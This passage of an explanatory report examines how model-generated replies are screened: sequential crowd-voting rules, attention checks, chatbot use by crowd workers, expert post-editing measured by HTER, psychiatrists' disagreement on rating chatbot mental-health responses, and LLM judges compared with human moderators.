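Parameswaran and colleagues proved that these probabilities don't depend on the order of the answers or on the rule that led to them. This greatly simplifies the search, because the only thing left to choose is when to stop asking questions. At any stopping point, the best verdict is to accept if the probability is above 50% and reject if it is below.

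Two sets of stopping points can be compared by their overall error and their average number of questions. The overall error is the chance that an item stops at each point times the chance that the verdict there is wrong, added up over all the points. In an example from the paper, half of the items are good, reviewers wrongly accept 20% of bad items and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, and each item gets two votes. Accepting after two yeses is wrong about 5% of the time. Rejecting after a split vote is wrong 36% of the time, but only a quarter of items get a split vote, and the overall error is 11.5%. The average number of questions is calculated the same way, with the number of questions asked by each point in place of the chance of a wrong verdict.

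Good stopping rules stop asking about an item early when the votes lean one way and keep asking when they are balanced. The savings are largest with poor reviewers. *Filtering with the Crowd* (Groz, Levin and colleagues, 2016) considers a case in which half of the items qualify, each answer is wrong 40% of the time and at most 10% of the final decisions may be wrong. A vote of fixed size needs 41 questions per item. Stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result reduces the average to 34, and choosing the stopping points well reduces it to 23.

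With better reviewers, who erred 20% to 25% of the time, and an error limit of 5%, Parameswaran and colleagues needed an average of about 3.85 questions per item. The best rule that stopped after a set number of yeses or a set number of noes needed about 5.6. They put the saving at $100,000 for a million items at ten cents a question, but their averages imply about $175,000. Raising the maximum number of questions per item lowered the average number asked, because a rule that can ask many questions about a few difficult items can stop sooner on the others.

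A limit on the overall error still allows some decisions that are little better than chance. Parameswaran and colleagues describe a stricter version for cases where a mistake would be disastrous, such as screening patients for a disease. This version applies the limit to every stopping point. It requires more questions, and sometimes no rule can meet the limit within the maximum number allowed.

### Unequal reviewers and unequal candidates

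The 2012 method assumes that all reviewers are equally good and all candidates equally hard to judge. Parameswaran and colleagues dropped both assumptions in their 2014 paper. Each reviewer has their own error rates in the newer method, so a yes from a careful reviewer is stronger evidence than a yes from a careless one.

This makes the grid unmanageable, because it would have to record who gave each answer. Each candidate instead gets two numbers: the current probability that it is usable, rounded to one of perhaps 10 or 20 levels, and the number of questions asked so far. The starting probability can also vary. If a classifier has already scored the candidates, one that starts at 95% may need no votes, while one at 50% may get several.

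The method allows for difficulty by treating the candidates as a mix with different error rates. In one example, one in ten usable candidates is hard, and reviewers wrongly reject 40% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. This also covers correlated mistakes, since a candidate that fools every reviewer, like the reply with the plausible statistic, counts as a very hard one. The organisation has to estimate beforehand how common such candidates are.

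Parameswaran and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 pieces of student work from the Stanford course, each with about ten marks from other students. When they used half of the marks, the median, which the course platform relied on, was off by 0.57 of a point on average. An optimised rule that treated all student markers alike was off by 0.40 in the main comparison, and one that used each marker's error rates was off by 0.27. The "correct" mark in this test was the best estimate from all the students' marks, so a mistake that most markers shared would not have shown up.

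### Test items and attention checks

To estimate a reviewer's error rates, an organisation can mix in hidden test items whose correct verdict is already known. It needs both usable and unusable items, because a reviewer who rarely passes a bad reply may still reject many good ones. It also needs many items, because a reviewer who gets 14 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 70%, give or take 20 percentage points. The Stanford students each marked 250 test submissions that staff had also graded.

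An attention check is a cruder kind of test item, meant to catch reviewers who aren't reading. Its answer is so obvious that anyone who reads the item should get it right. A single yes-or-no check offers little protection, since a person who guesses will pass it half the time.

For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood hired 124 Prolific workers to compare short hotel summaries written by a language model with the hotels' descriptions and mark errors. Each worker judged eight summaries and two attention checks, one of which described a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. The researchers ran three pilots, admitted only workers with approval rates above 90% and paid a bonus for passing the checks, but only 24% of the workers passed.

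Workers often marked errors that weren't there. In-house specialists checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The problem was worse with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. In a screening stage, these mistakes would be false rejects, which the organisation might well blame on the model.

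The same paper used older judgments in which people only had to say what kind of error a summary contained, if any. After the researchers removed everyone who failed the single attention check, roughly two thirds of the judgments remained (19 to 22 of the 30 on each summary). The comparison isn't exact because passing one check is easier than passing two, but marking the precise words at fault was probably also harder than naming the type of error.

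### Reviewers who use a chatbot

Attention checks don't reliably keep out chatbots. When Schmidtová and colleagues tried language models on a check that most of their workers failed, two of the models passed.

Estimates of how many crowd workers use chatbots vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one for a task that involved summarising abstracts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants showed signs of chatbot use. It also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a chatbot after the researchers asked them not to.

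Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a more reassuring study, which found very little sign of AI agents on most survey platforms. Mechanical Turk was the exception, at 16%, but the suspicious answers there were so poor that they probably came from scripted bots rather than AI agents. Both results can be right, because a person who pastes questions into a chatbot is not an AI agent.

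Researchers mostly have to guess whether a crowd worker used a language model to write an answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers that a language model seemed to have written. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28 people. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

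Chatbot use is even harder to detect in yes/no verdicts than in written answers, because verdicts have no style to inspect. But a chatbot saves the most effort on writing tasks, so reviewers who only have to click a button may be less tempted to use one.

Reviewers who ask the same chatbot are likely to get the same answer, which makes a majority vote less useful. Suppose 40% of reviewers do this and the chatbot always gives them the same answer. With three reviewers per candidate, at least two of the votes will come from the chatbot 35% of the time. In those cases the chatbot's answer decides the majority, even though the organisation has paid for three reviews.

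### What non-experts can judge

Non-experts are good enough when the fault is visible in the candidate and recognising it takes only ordinary knowledge. They can see that a reply makes no sense, insults someone or ignores the post. The 88.1% agreement on simple requests in the test by Zhao and colleagues is encouraging, since the workers had the relevant rule in front of them. Non-experts do worse when they have to compare the candidate with a long document, as the hotel study found.

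Non-expert reviewers also do worse when the answer isn't visible. Groz and colleagues measured crowd workers' error rates on several everyday questions. Workers asked whether a dish contained dairy wrongly said yes for 11% of the dishes without it and missed 27% of those with it. They missed 57% of the dishes with eggs. For garlic, they wrongly said yes for 44% of the dishes without it and missed 48% of those with it, so a yes multiplied the odds that a dish contained garlic by only 0.52 / 0.44, or about 1.2. Matching one yes from the reviewer in the running example would take about four such votes.

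A non-expert's vote on a specialist fact can provide no information. A reviewer who has no idea whether a drug dose is correct will pass right and wrong doses at the same rate, so a yes doesn't change the odds that the dose is correct. The same reviewer may still do very well on hidden test items if none of them contains a wrong dose.

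## What expert reviewers add, and where they disagree

A clinician would notice a wrong drug dose that a non-expert couldn't tell from the right one. Experts can also correct a model's output, which reviewers who only vote yes or no can't do. But two experts may want different corrections, and they sometimes disagree about whether anything is wrong.

### Accept, edit or discard

An expert who accepts a candidate unchanged needs only the time to read it and check its facts. Editing also takes time to make the correction, while discarding takes the reading time and yields nothing. The reviewers in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* could accept, edit or discard each reply, as the 2020 operators could. They were told to discard any reply that broke the NGOs' guidelines and to check any facts and statistics.

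Reviewers differ on when to discard a draft instead of editing it, so acceptance rates and editing effort are only meaningful together. A reviewer who discards every difficult draft will seem to receive drafts that need very little editing, because the average editing effort excludes discarded drafts.

The usual measure of that effort is HTER. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, started from the amount of editing a person would need to turn a machine translation into a given reference translation. In the human-targeted version, the reference is the machine's own output after a person has corrected it. A program finds the smallest number of edits that leads from the draft to the corrected text:

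HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the corrected text

Each inserted, deleted or replaced word counts as one edit. Moving a run of words also counts as one edit, however long the run is.

In the 2021 project, GPT-2 answered a homophobic post with "Being gay is not a problem, it is about orientation", and a reviewer changed the ending to "being homophobic is". That takes three substitutions and one deletion, and the corrected reply has nine words, so the HTER is 4/9, or 0.44. Another draft defended Jews against the charge that they carried out the September 11 attacks by saying that "Muslims" had done it. The reviewer changed this to "al Qaeda extremists", which took three edits in 24 words and gives an HTER of 0.13.

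The correction with the low score removed an accusation against a whole religion, while the one with the high score mostly improved a weak line. HTER measures how many words were changed, regardless of how much they matter. *LocQE* (2026), a method for predicting translation quality, therefore subtracts extra points when a reviewer had to correct a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated. It also uses a different measure of editing distance, because edit rates are unstable on short texts. Most replies to hate speech are also short.

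### Where the limit of 0.4 comes from

The limit of 0.4, above which editing supposedly takes as much effort as rewriting, comes from Turchi, Negri and Federico (2013), in *Coping with the Subjectivity of Human Judgements in MT Quality Estimation*. They wanted to separate machine translations worth correcting from those better rewritten. An earlier guideline for translators was to start again if more than 70% of the text needed editing, but there was no evidence for that threshold.

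Turchi and colleagues had 1,832 English news sentences with three Spanish versions of each: a machine's draft, a corrected draft, and a translation made without seeing the draft. They reasoned that if a correction differs from the draft as much as an independent translation does, the translator has in effect started again. They trained a classifier to tell corrections from independent translations using 22 features, such as the number of shared words and the longest shared sequence. It labelled 1,394 of the corrections as real edits and the other 438 as rewrites. The two groups separated at an HTER of about 0.4.

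The limit therefore marks the point at which a corrected text starts to look like a new one. It doesn't measure editing time, and nobody timed the translators to find it. Turchi and colleagues note that a sentence whose first 30% is correct can be quicker to fix than one in which half the words are correct but scattered. A program they trained on their labels to predict which drafts are useful did worse on test sentences sorted by editing time than on those sorted by HTER.

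The 0.4 threshold may also be too low for replies to hate speech. Translators have little choice about content, so independent translations of the same sentence share many words. Two independent replies to the same hateful post may share hardly any, so a reply written from scratch would probably differ from the model's draft by far more than 0.4. A reply with an HTER of 0.45 may still draw heavily on the model's draft.

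### Trained annotators and a model that learned from them

Professional operators are scarce, so in 2021 Fanton, Bonaldi, Tekiroğlu and Guerini trained three student interns for two weeks as a middle tier between non-experts and experts. The interns read NGO guidelines, 880 hateful posts paired with replies, all written for the project by 20 NGO experts, and 100 pairs that an expert had edited. They then practised editing and discussed the results with an NGO operator.

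Expert reviewers' training helped them make corrections that an untrained reviewer might not have made. One draft mentioned a rise in hate crimes but, in the same sentence, gave a figure for their fall since 2014. The corrected version states that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on the 880 pairs and used it to generate new ones, which the interns reviewed until they had accepted about 500 (620 in the first loop). The researchers then added the accepted pairs to the training data, trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all of it, and repeated the process. After four loops they had 3,000 pairs. They then tried four changes to the generator, each of which produced about 500 more.

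| Stage | Accepted | Accepted unchanged | HTER | Repetition rate | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 37.3% | 1.5% | 0.44 | 3.75 | 3.2 |
| Loop 2 | 35.9% | 1.9% | 0.41 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| Loop 3 | 52.7% | 5.7% | 0.35 | 5.88 | 3.3 |
| Loop 4 | 61.0% | 10.9% | 0.27 | 7.96 | 4.5 |
| Outside posts | 58.2% | 5.1% | 0.33 | 5.49 | 2.1 |
| Debate training | 62.4% | 6.4% | 0.31 | 5.47 | 2.1 |
| Group labels | 63.6% | 3.3% | 0.37 | 5.99 | 3.1 |
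| All three changes | 70.4% | 4.2% | 0.35 | 5.59 | 2.1 |

The figures cover posts and replies together. Imbalance measures how unevenly the pairs cover the targeted groups, with 0 for a perfectly even spread.

The interns would have to read about 1,340 pairs to get 500 accepted ones at the first loop's acceptance rate, but only 820 at the fourth loop's. They also corrected less in each pair. HTER fell from 0.46 to 0.33 even among the pairs they edited, so the improvement wasn't only due to more pairs needing no edits. Some of it may have come from the interns themselves, since the same three people reviewed every loop and could have grown used to the model's style over the months.

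Meanwhile, the pairs became more alike. Pairs that interns accepted unchanged tended to be short and stereotyped, such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion", and every accepted pair became a training example for the next loop. The repetition rate of the replies alone rose from 2.44 to 5.69, almost the level that the strict non-expert filter had produced in 2020. By the fourth loop, over half of the pairs were about Muslims, and pairs about Jews, migrants and disabled people were disappearing.

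This kind of loop can turn a mild preference into a large imbalance. Suppose the drafts start evenly divided between two groups, and reviewers accept 60% of the drafts about the first group and 40% of those about the second. The accepted pairs then divide 60 to 40. If each new model reproduces the division in the pairs accepted before it and the reviewers don't change, the ratio of the first group to the second is multiplied by 1.5 in each loop. After four loops, 84% of the accepted pairs concern the first group. The real drift was slower because the original 880 pairs stayed in the training data. Fanton and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for each group, so the model's own tendencies may have caused more of the imbalance than the interns' choices.

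The researchers changed the generator to address both problems. They prompted one version of GPT-2 with offensive statements from an outside collection, using equal numbers for each group. In another version, they added the targeted group's name to the marker that opens each post. They first trained a third version on 128,178 pairs of opposing claims from the debating website Kialo, and the last version combined all these changes. The interns also saw only the first five pairs of each generated batch, which kept any one group from dominating.

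These changes made the coverage of groups more even but only partly restored variety. Repetition fell from nearly 8 to between 5.5 and 6, still above its level in loop 2. The interns accepted more pairs from three of the four versions than they had in loop 4, but had to edit more of them.

Before settling on these versions, the researchers looked at a GPT-2 trained only on the Kialo claims, which taught it to debate but not what an NGO stands for. It answered a call to kill all Jews by offering alternatives, such as converting them to Buddhism. This has the form of a counter-argument, but anyone who had read the NGO guidelines would discard it.

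### Twenty-three professionals and a newer model

For *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) wrote 108 posts that combined hatred with a false or misleading claim. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write three two-sentence replies to each post. One reply followed NGO guidelines and drew on NGO reports about stereotypes. Another followed a fact-checkers' code and drew on a fact-checking article. The third followed mixed guidelines and drew on both kinds of source.

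Twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers then revised the 324 replies, with one expert for each reply. They left about 40% unchanged.

| Guidelines | Reviewers | Replies | Edited | HTER, all replies | HTER, edited replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| NGO | NGO operators | 108 | 73% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Mixed | Fact-checkers | 32 | 44% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
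| Mixed | NGO operators | 76 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The experts spent 44 hours reviewing the replies, or about eight minutes per reply. In 2019, NGO operators took about as long to write each reply from scratch for the CONAN collection. The tasks differed, so the model may still have helped. The 2026 experts had to check each reply against its source documents and mark the passages that supported it, even when they changed nothing, so better drafts reduce typing time more than checking time.

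When the experts edited replies, they removed repetitive phrasing that a reader of a single reply might not notice. GPT-4o mini's replies often included the phrase "it's important to recognize", and those written in the style of a fact-checker repeatedly used the same words to call claims false. In the replies written to NGO guidelines, editing reduced the repetition rate from 7.27 to 5.50. Editing made this collection more varied, whereas selecting replies had made the 2020 collection more uniform. The experts also split long sentences, which made the replies easier to read.

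Six graduate-level volunteers compared drafts with edited versions, without knowing which was which. They saw only the most heavily edited replies, those with an HTER of at least 0.39. Out of 99 comparisons per criterion, they preferred the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for giving precise and exhaustive information, and 63 times for sounding natural.

When two volunteers judged the same pair, they made the same choice only 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. The kappa for naturalness was zero. Several volunteers found the two versions hard to tell apart, and a person who sees no difference will pick the edited one half the time, which pulls all the results towards 50%. The experts' edits may therefore have helped more than the preferences suggest. But the comparison can't show whether lighter edits, such as correcting a single wrong figure, helped.

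### Why some professions edit more

Overall, NGO operators edited 71% of replies and fact-checkers edited 45%. Much of that gap could come from differences in the drafts, since each profession mostly worked on its own kind. Only the mixed replies went to both professions, and operators edited 68% of these, compared with 44% for fact-checkers. With 32 mixed replies in one group and 76 in the other, the true difference could be between about 5 and 45 percentage points, and the range is probably wider because each expert handled several replies.

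Fact-checkers and NGO operators look for different things. One draft included a concession that Barack Obama had voiced concerns about immigration and ended with a sentence about what immigrants contribute to society. A fact-checker added that the remark dated from 2005 and deleted the last sentence because it had no place in a neutral fact-check. An NGO operator might well have kept it, since the NGO guidelines include supporting the people under attack. In the mixed replies, the operators mostly cut "it's important to recognize", while the fact-checkers left it in more often. Martone and colleagues suggest that the fact-checkers were less tired of the phrase because they had seen it less in their own batch.

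The quality of the drafts mattered too. Both professions made smaller changes to the mixed replies than to those written for their own profession.

Translators show the same pattern. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave machine translations of research abstracts on language technology to 16 researchers in that field and to four people from the translation profession, including students and teachers. The researchers edited roughly twice as much as the translators. In the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected, the researchers left 68 of 353 faulty passages untouched, compared with 131 of 358 for the translators. The researchers also introduced errors into slightly more passages that had been correct (33, compared with 26).

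Here the translators made fewer edits and missed more mistakes than the researchers. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators learn to change only what is necessary, and that they may not have recognised the wrong technical terms. Many of the researchers also had the advantage of correcting abstracts of their own papers. A manager can't tell from a falling edit rate alone whether the model has improved or the reviewers have missed its mistakes. Editing speed doesn't settle the question either, since in *QE4PE* (2025) it varied widely among professional editors and had no clear link to how much the text improved.

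### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts with the same training can disagree just as much. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. In one, the writer hints that an after-work routine has become "elaborate", and in a blunter version the writer admits to drinking far more than before. Four language models wrote the responses, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one.

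The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising together. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and boundaries (how clearly the chatbot conveys its limits and when to seek professional help).

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters or noise. Values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, all below 0.40 and therefore poor.

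Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three psychiatrists, this gives 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening, matching the values Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and 8 for active listening.

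Some of the low values have a fairly harmless cause, which is that agreement statistics fall when there are few real differences to detect. This happened with the hospital checklist, despite 97% agreement, and the psychiatrists gave most responses good marks for safety, with averages between 3.9 and 4.8. Differences in strictness also lower the values. Among the psychiatrists, Rater A averaged 4.19 across all factors and Rater C averaged 3.64. This version of the intraclass correlation counts even a constant gap between raters as disagreement, though an organisation could correct for one by subtracting each rater's average.

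Subtracting Rater C's average would not fix the ratings for boundaries, because C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, which leaves almost no variation to compare. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4.

Interviews afterwards suggested why the raters disagreed. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was satisfied with its boundaries if it didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, because it couldn't know how isolated a user was or who the user might consult. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold response might make them close the chat.

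Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3. In the rubric, a 3 for boundaries means a response has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought that about these responses, and a model trained on the averages would learn a standard that neither of them holds. Adding 29 more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of the 32 agreed with A and how many with C.

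The raters also disagreed more on topics where mistakes are more dangerous. Ratings of responses about suicide and about hallucinations differed from the three raters' average by 0.60 of a point, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.14 of a point.

Clinical philosophy is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but three psychiatrists are too few to establish it. Each philosophy has only one representative, so the study can't separate the philosophy's effect from that person's habits. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study also didn't measure how consistent each one was. C gave the highest harm scores, and a 5 in the rubric used by Jafari and colleagues means no foreseeable harm, so C judged the responses safer than the other two did. The paper,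 however, cites those scores as evidence that C consistently saw the responses as weaker and more harmful.

### Whether clearer criteria would help

Part of the disagreement over boundaries seems to come from a fault in the rubric. A response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A response that recommends care without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide whether the recommendation or the missing disclosure mattered more. Two yes-or-no questions would avoid this: does the response state that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help when the user needs it? A and C would probably answer both the same way.

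*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for chatbots talking with people at risk of suicide, has a more specific rubric of this kind. Reviewers judge whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks clarifying questions, guides the user to human help, keeps a supportive tone and reminds the user of the limits of AI. The rubric covers only safety, not whether the conversation helps the person. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used this rubric to rate conversations independently so that researchers could measure how consistent their ratings were. The clinicians' consensus then served as the reference for testing an LLM judge.

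Jafari and colleagues doubt that more preparation would have brought their psychiatrists into agreement. They argue that long discussions may teach experts to conform, and that full agreement would have required one of them to give up a position that is defensible in psychiatry. Their argument seems right about whether a chatbot must always disclose that it is one, but less convincing about whether a particular response did so, since anyone can check that by reading it.

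A clearer rubric increases agreement because the people who write it make the contested choice. Once they decide that disclosure is compulsory, reviewers can apply that rule 360 times without having to agree with the reasons for it. The reviewers agree more often about whether responses follow the rule, but a psychiatrist who thinks the rule is wrong will still think so. For criteria without a settled rule, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping the ratings from each approach separate instead of averaging them.

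### What an expert's approval covers

An expert's approval deserves the most trust on points that someone else could look up, such as a dose, a date, or whether a report contains the statistic a reply attributes to it. The experts who revised GPT-4o mini's replies marked the supporting passages, so a colleague can check their work without repeating all of it.

Expert approval also certifies that a candidate meets a professional standard, but standards differ between professions. When Martone and colleagues showed the finished replies to crowd workers, the fact-checkers' replies did well at correcting the false claim, but one reader said a reply "didn't really tackle the stereotype". The NGO replies addressed the stereotype better but corrected the claim less well. Experts had approved both kinds of reply, each by the rules of their own profession. Replies written to mixed guidelines did about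 as well as the better of the two on each task, which suggests that the instructions mattered as much as the expertise.

The number of experts involved is weak evidence of how much they agreed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping to improve the chatbot, and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of the company's "desired behavior". This measures how well the model follows a standard OpenAI adopted. Experts like A and C could both have contributed to that standard and still disagree about the result.

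No reviewer can tell from the text alone how a response will affect the person who reads it. The psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring response may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years, and that the same words can help one patient and harm another. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The counter-narrative studies have the same limitation. Martone and colleagues asked readers how well each reply would discourage others from agreeing with the hateful post, so the readers were guessing at other people's reactions. Researchers would have to follow the people who read a reply to find out whether it changes anyone's mind, or whether a chatbot's advice gets anyone into treatment.

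## Automated filters compared with human reviewers

Automated filters still depend on human judgment, because people supply the past verdicts used to train a classifier and write the policy given to an LLM judge.

### Past verdicts or a written policy

To build a classifier, an organisation collects candidates that people have already accepted or rejected, usually thousands of them (2,746 for the 2020 ALBERT filter). Training adjusts the model until its scores match those verdicts as closely as possible. Its score for a new candidate then estimates how likely the same reviewers would be to reject it. A classifier is fast and cheap to run, but it also learns any mistakes its reviewers share, and when the policy changes, the organisation has to collect new verdicts and retrain it.

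Classifiers work best when reviewers follow firm rules. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, explains that platforms write frontline reviewers' policies as strict rules that leave as little room for personal judgment as possible. This makes the reviewers' verdicts more consistent and therefore easier for a classifier to predict.

An LLM judge can be used without any past verdicts. Its prompt contains the policy, the candidate and a request for an answer in a fixed format. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in which experts review the policy text in the prompt and the model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Engineers can rewrite a prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a large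 team of reviewers is slow and expensive.

LLM judges need a detailed policy to moderate content well. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested LLM judges on posts from the social network Bluesky. Judges that received only short definitions of the forbidden categories flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. For Google's Gemini 3.5, past decisions given as examples worked about as well as the written rules (F1 of 0.59 and 0.60) but cost about three times as much. Llama Guard, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap, so specialised training on one list of harms may make a model worse at applying another.

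### Setting the threshold and checking it

Moderation researchers usually count harmful items as the positives, whereas usable replies were the positives in the earlier tables. In the moderation figures below, recall is the share of harmful items caught, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. A miss is a false accept, and a false alarm is a false reject.

Changing an LLM judge's prompt can have the same effect as moving a classifier's score threshold. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a "golden set" of adult content that experts had labelled. One prompt was meant to keep false alarms low, and the other to balance false alarms against missed violations. The balanced prompt caught 24 more of every 100 items that broke the rules, but also flagged 17 more of every 100 that didn't.

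*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of automated moderators, compares such options with a simple cost formula:

cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × c × miss rate

Here p is the share of candidates that are harmful and c is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Suppose 5% of drafts are harmful. A lenient filter misses 40% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless drafts, while a strict one misses 10% and wrongly flags 20%. If the two kinds of error matter equally, the lenient filter is much better, with 0.039 errors per draft against 0.195. The strict filter is better if one miss is worse than about 11 false alarms. An NGO would surely consider publishing an insult far worse than that.

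The share of harmful items also determines how many flags are correct. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a platform where 0.1% of content breaks a rule. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items there will produce about as many false alarms as real detections.

Hate speech on Twitter was almost that rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave a classifier both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, though only about one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful. Pools of model drafts often contain a much larger share of bad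 items (operators rejected 55% of the unfiltered replies in 2020), so a filter may do much better on drafts than on a platform's posts. An organisation therefore has to test its filter on the kind of material it will receive.

Without that test, a poor judge can go unnoticed. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a working system that wrote database queries. Nobody had compared its final judge, GPT-4o mini, with people. The judge's kappa with two human annotators was 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on a set drawn mainly from queries it had flagged. It often rejected a query because the results contained unfamiliar codes such as "E" and "z", though nothing in the question required leaving them out.

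Rewriting the prompt raised the 0.04 figure to 0.37 at best. Two stronger models reached about 0.7 on the same cases and over 0.9 on the random sample, and one cost about 1/300 as much per call as the other. An organisation needs human labels to compare models against before it can tell that a cheaper one performs about as well.

The check also has to continue after launch. Pinterest regularly tests its judge on newly labelled content, to see whether it works on new material, and on a fixed older set. If the score on the fixed set shifts, the cause must be a technical fault or an unnoticed change in the system.

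### How closely models match people

Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement in their 14 political science tasks with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for several annotators. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

| Tasks | Students with one another | Models with students, excluding the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven clearer tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
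| Seven harder tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The crowd workers consistently agreed with the students less than the models did. After the team rewrote one vague set of instructions, the students' agreement with one another on that task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models did about as well. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

The students, who also wrote the paper, knew the field but had no training on the individual tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more and been harder to match. The crowd workers saw only 20 texts per study, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them most. None of the tasks was about safety, and a model that can tell whether a speech concerns taxes may still miss an insult in a reply.

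*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) covers material closer to moderation. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. Professional reviewers and several models checked 1,500 social media videos for drugs and alcohol, for death and conflict, or for children's content. The models answered narrow questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and a single yes flagged the video.

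| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |

Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse than the professionals almost entirely because it raised more false alarms. It missed no more of the risky videos than they did, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged around 150 of the 677 harmless videos, compared with about 15 for the professionals.

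The professionals' accuracy score is probably too high. Their own verdicts served as the labels, and their accuracy was measured by a senior colleague who checked a sample and may have let doubtful verdicts stand. This leniency was not applied to the models. The models are also long out of date, so the gap in accuracy may well have narrowed since.

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on safety content. Two of the authors labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. On 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, the results were:

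| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

On another 1,000 posts, all of which Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, each of these models had an F1 of 0.92. The scores on random posts are much lower, largely because unsafe posts are rare there. The random sample had fewer than 30 of them, so when a model's measured recall is 0.67, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

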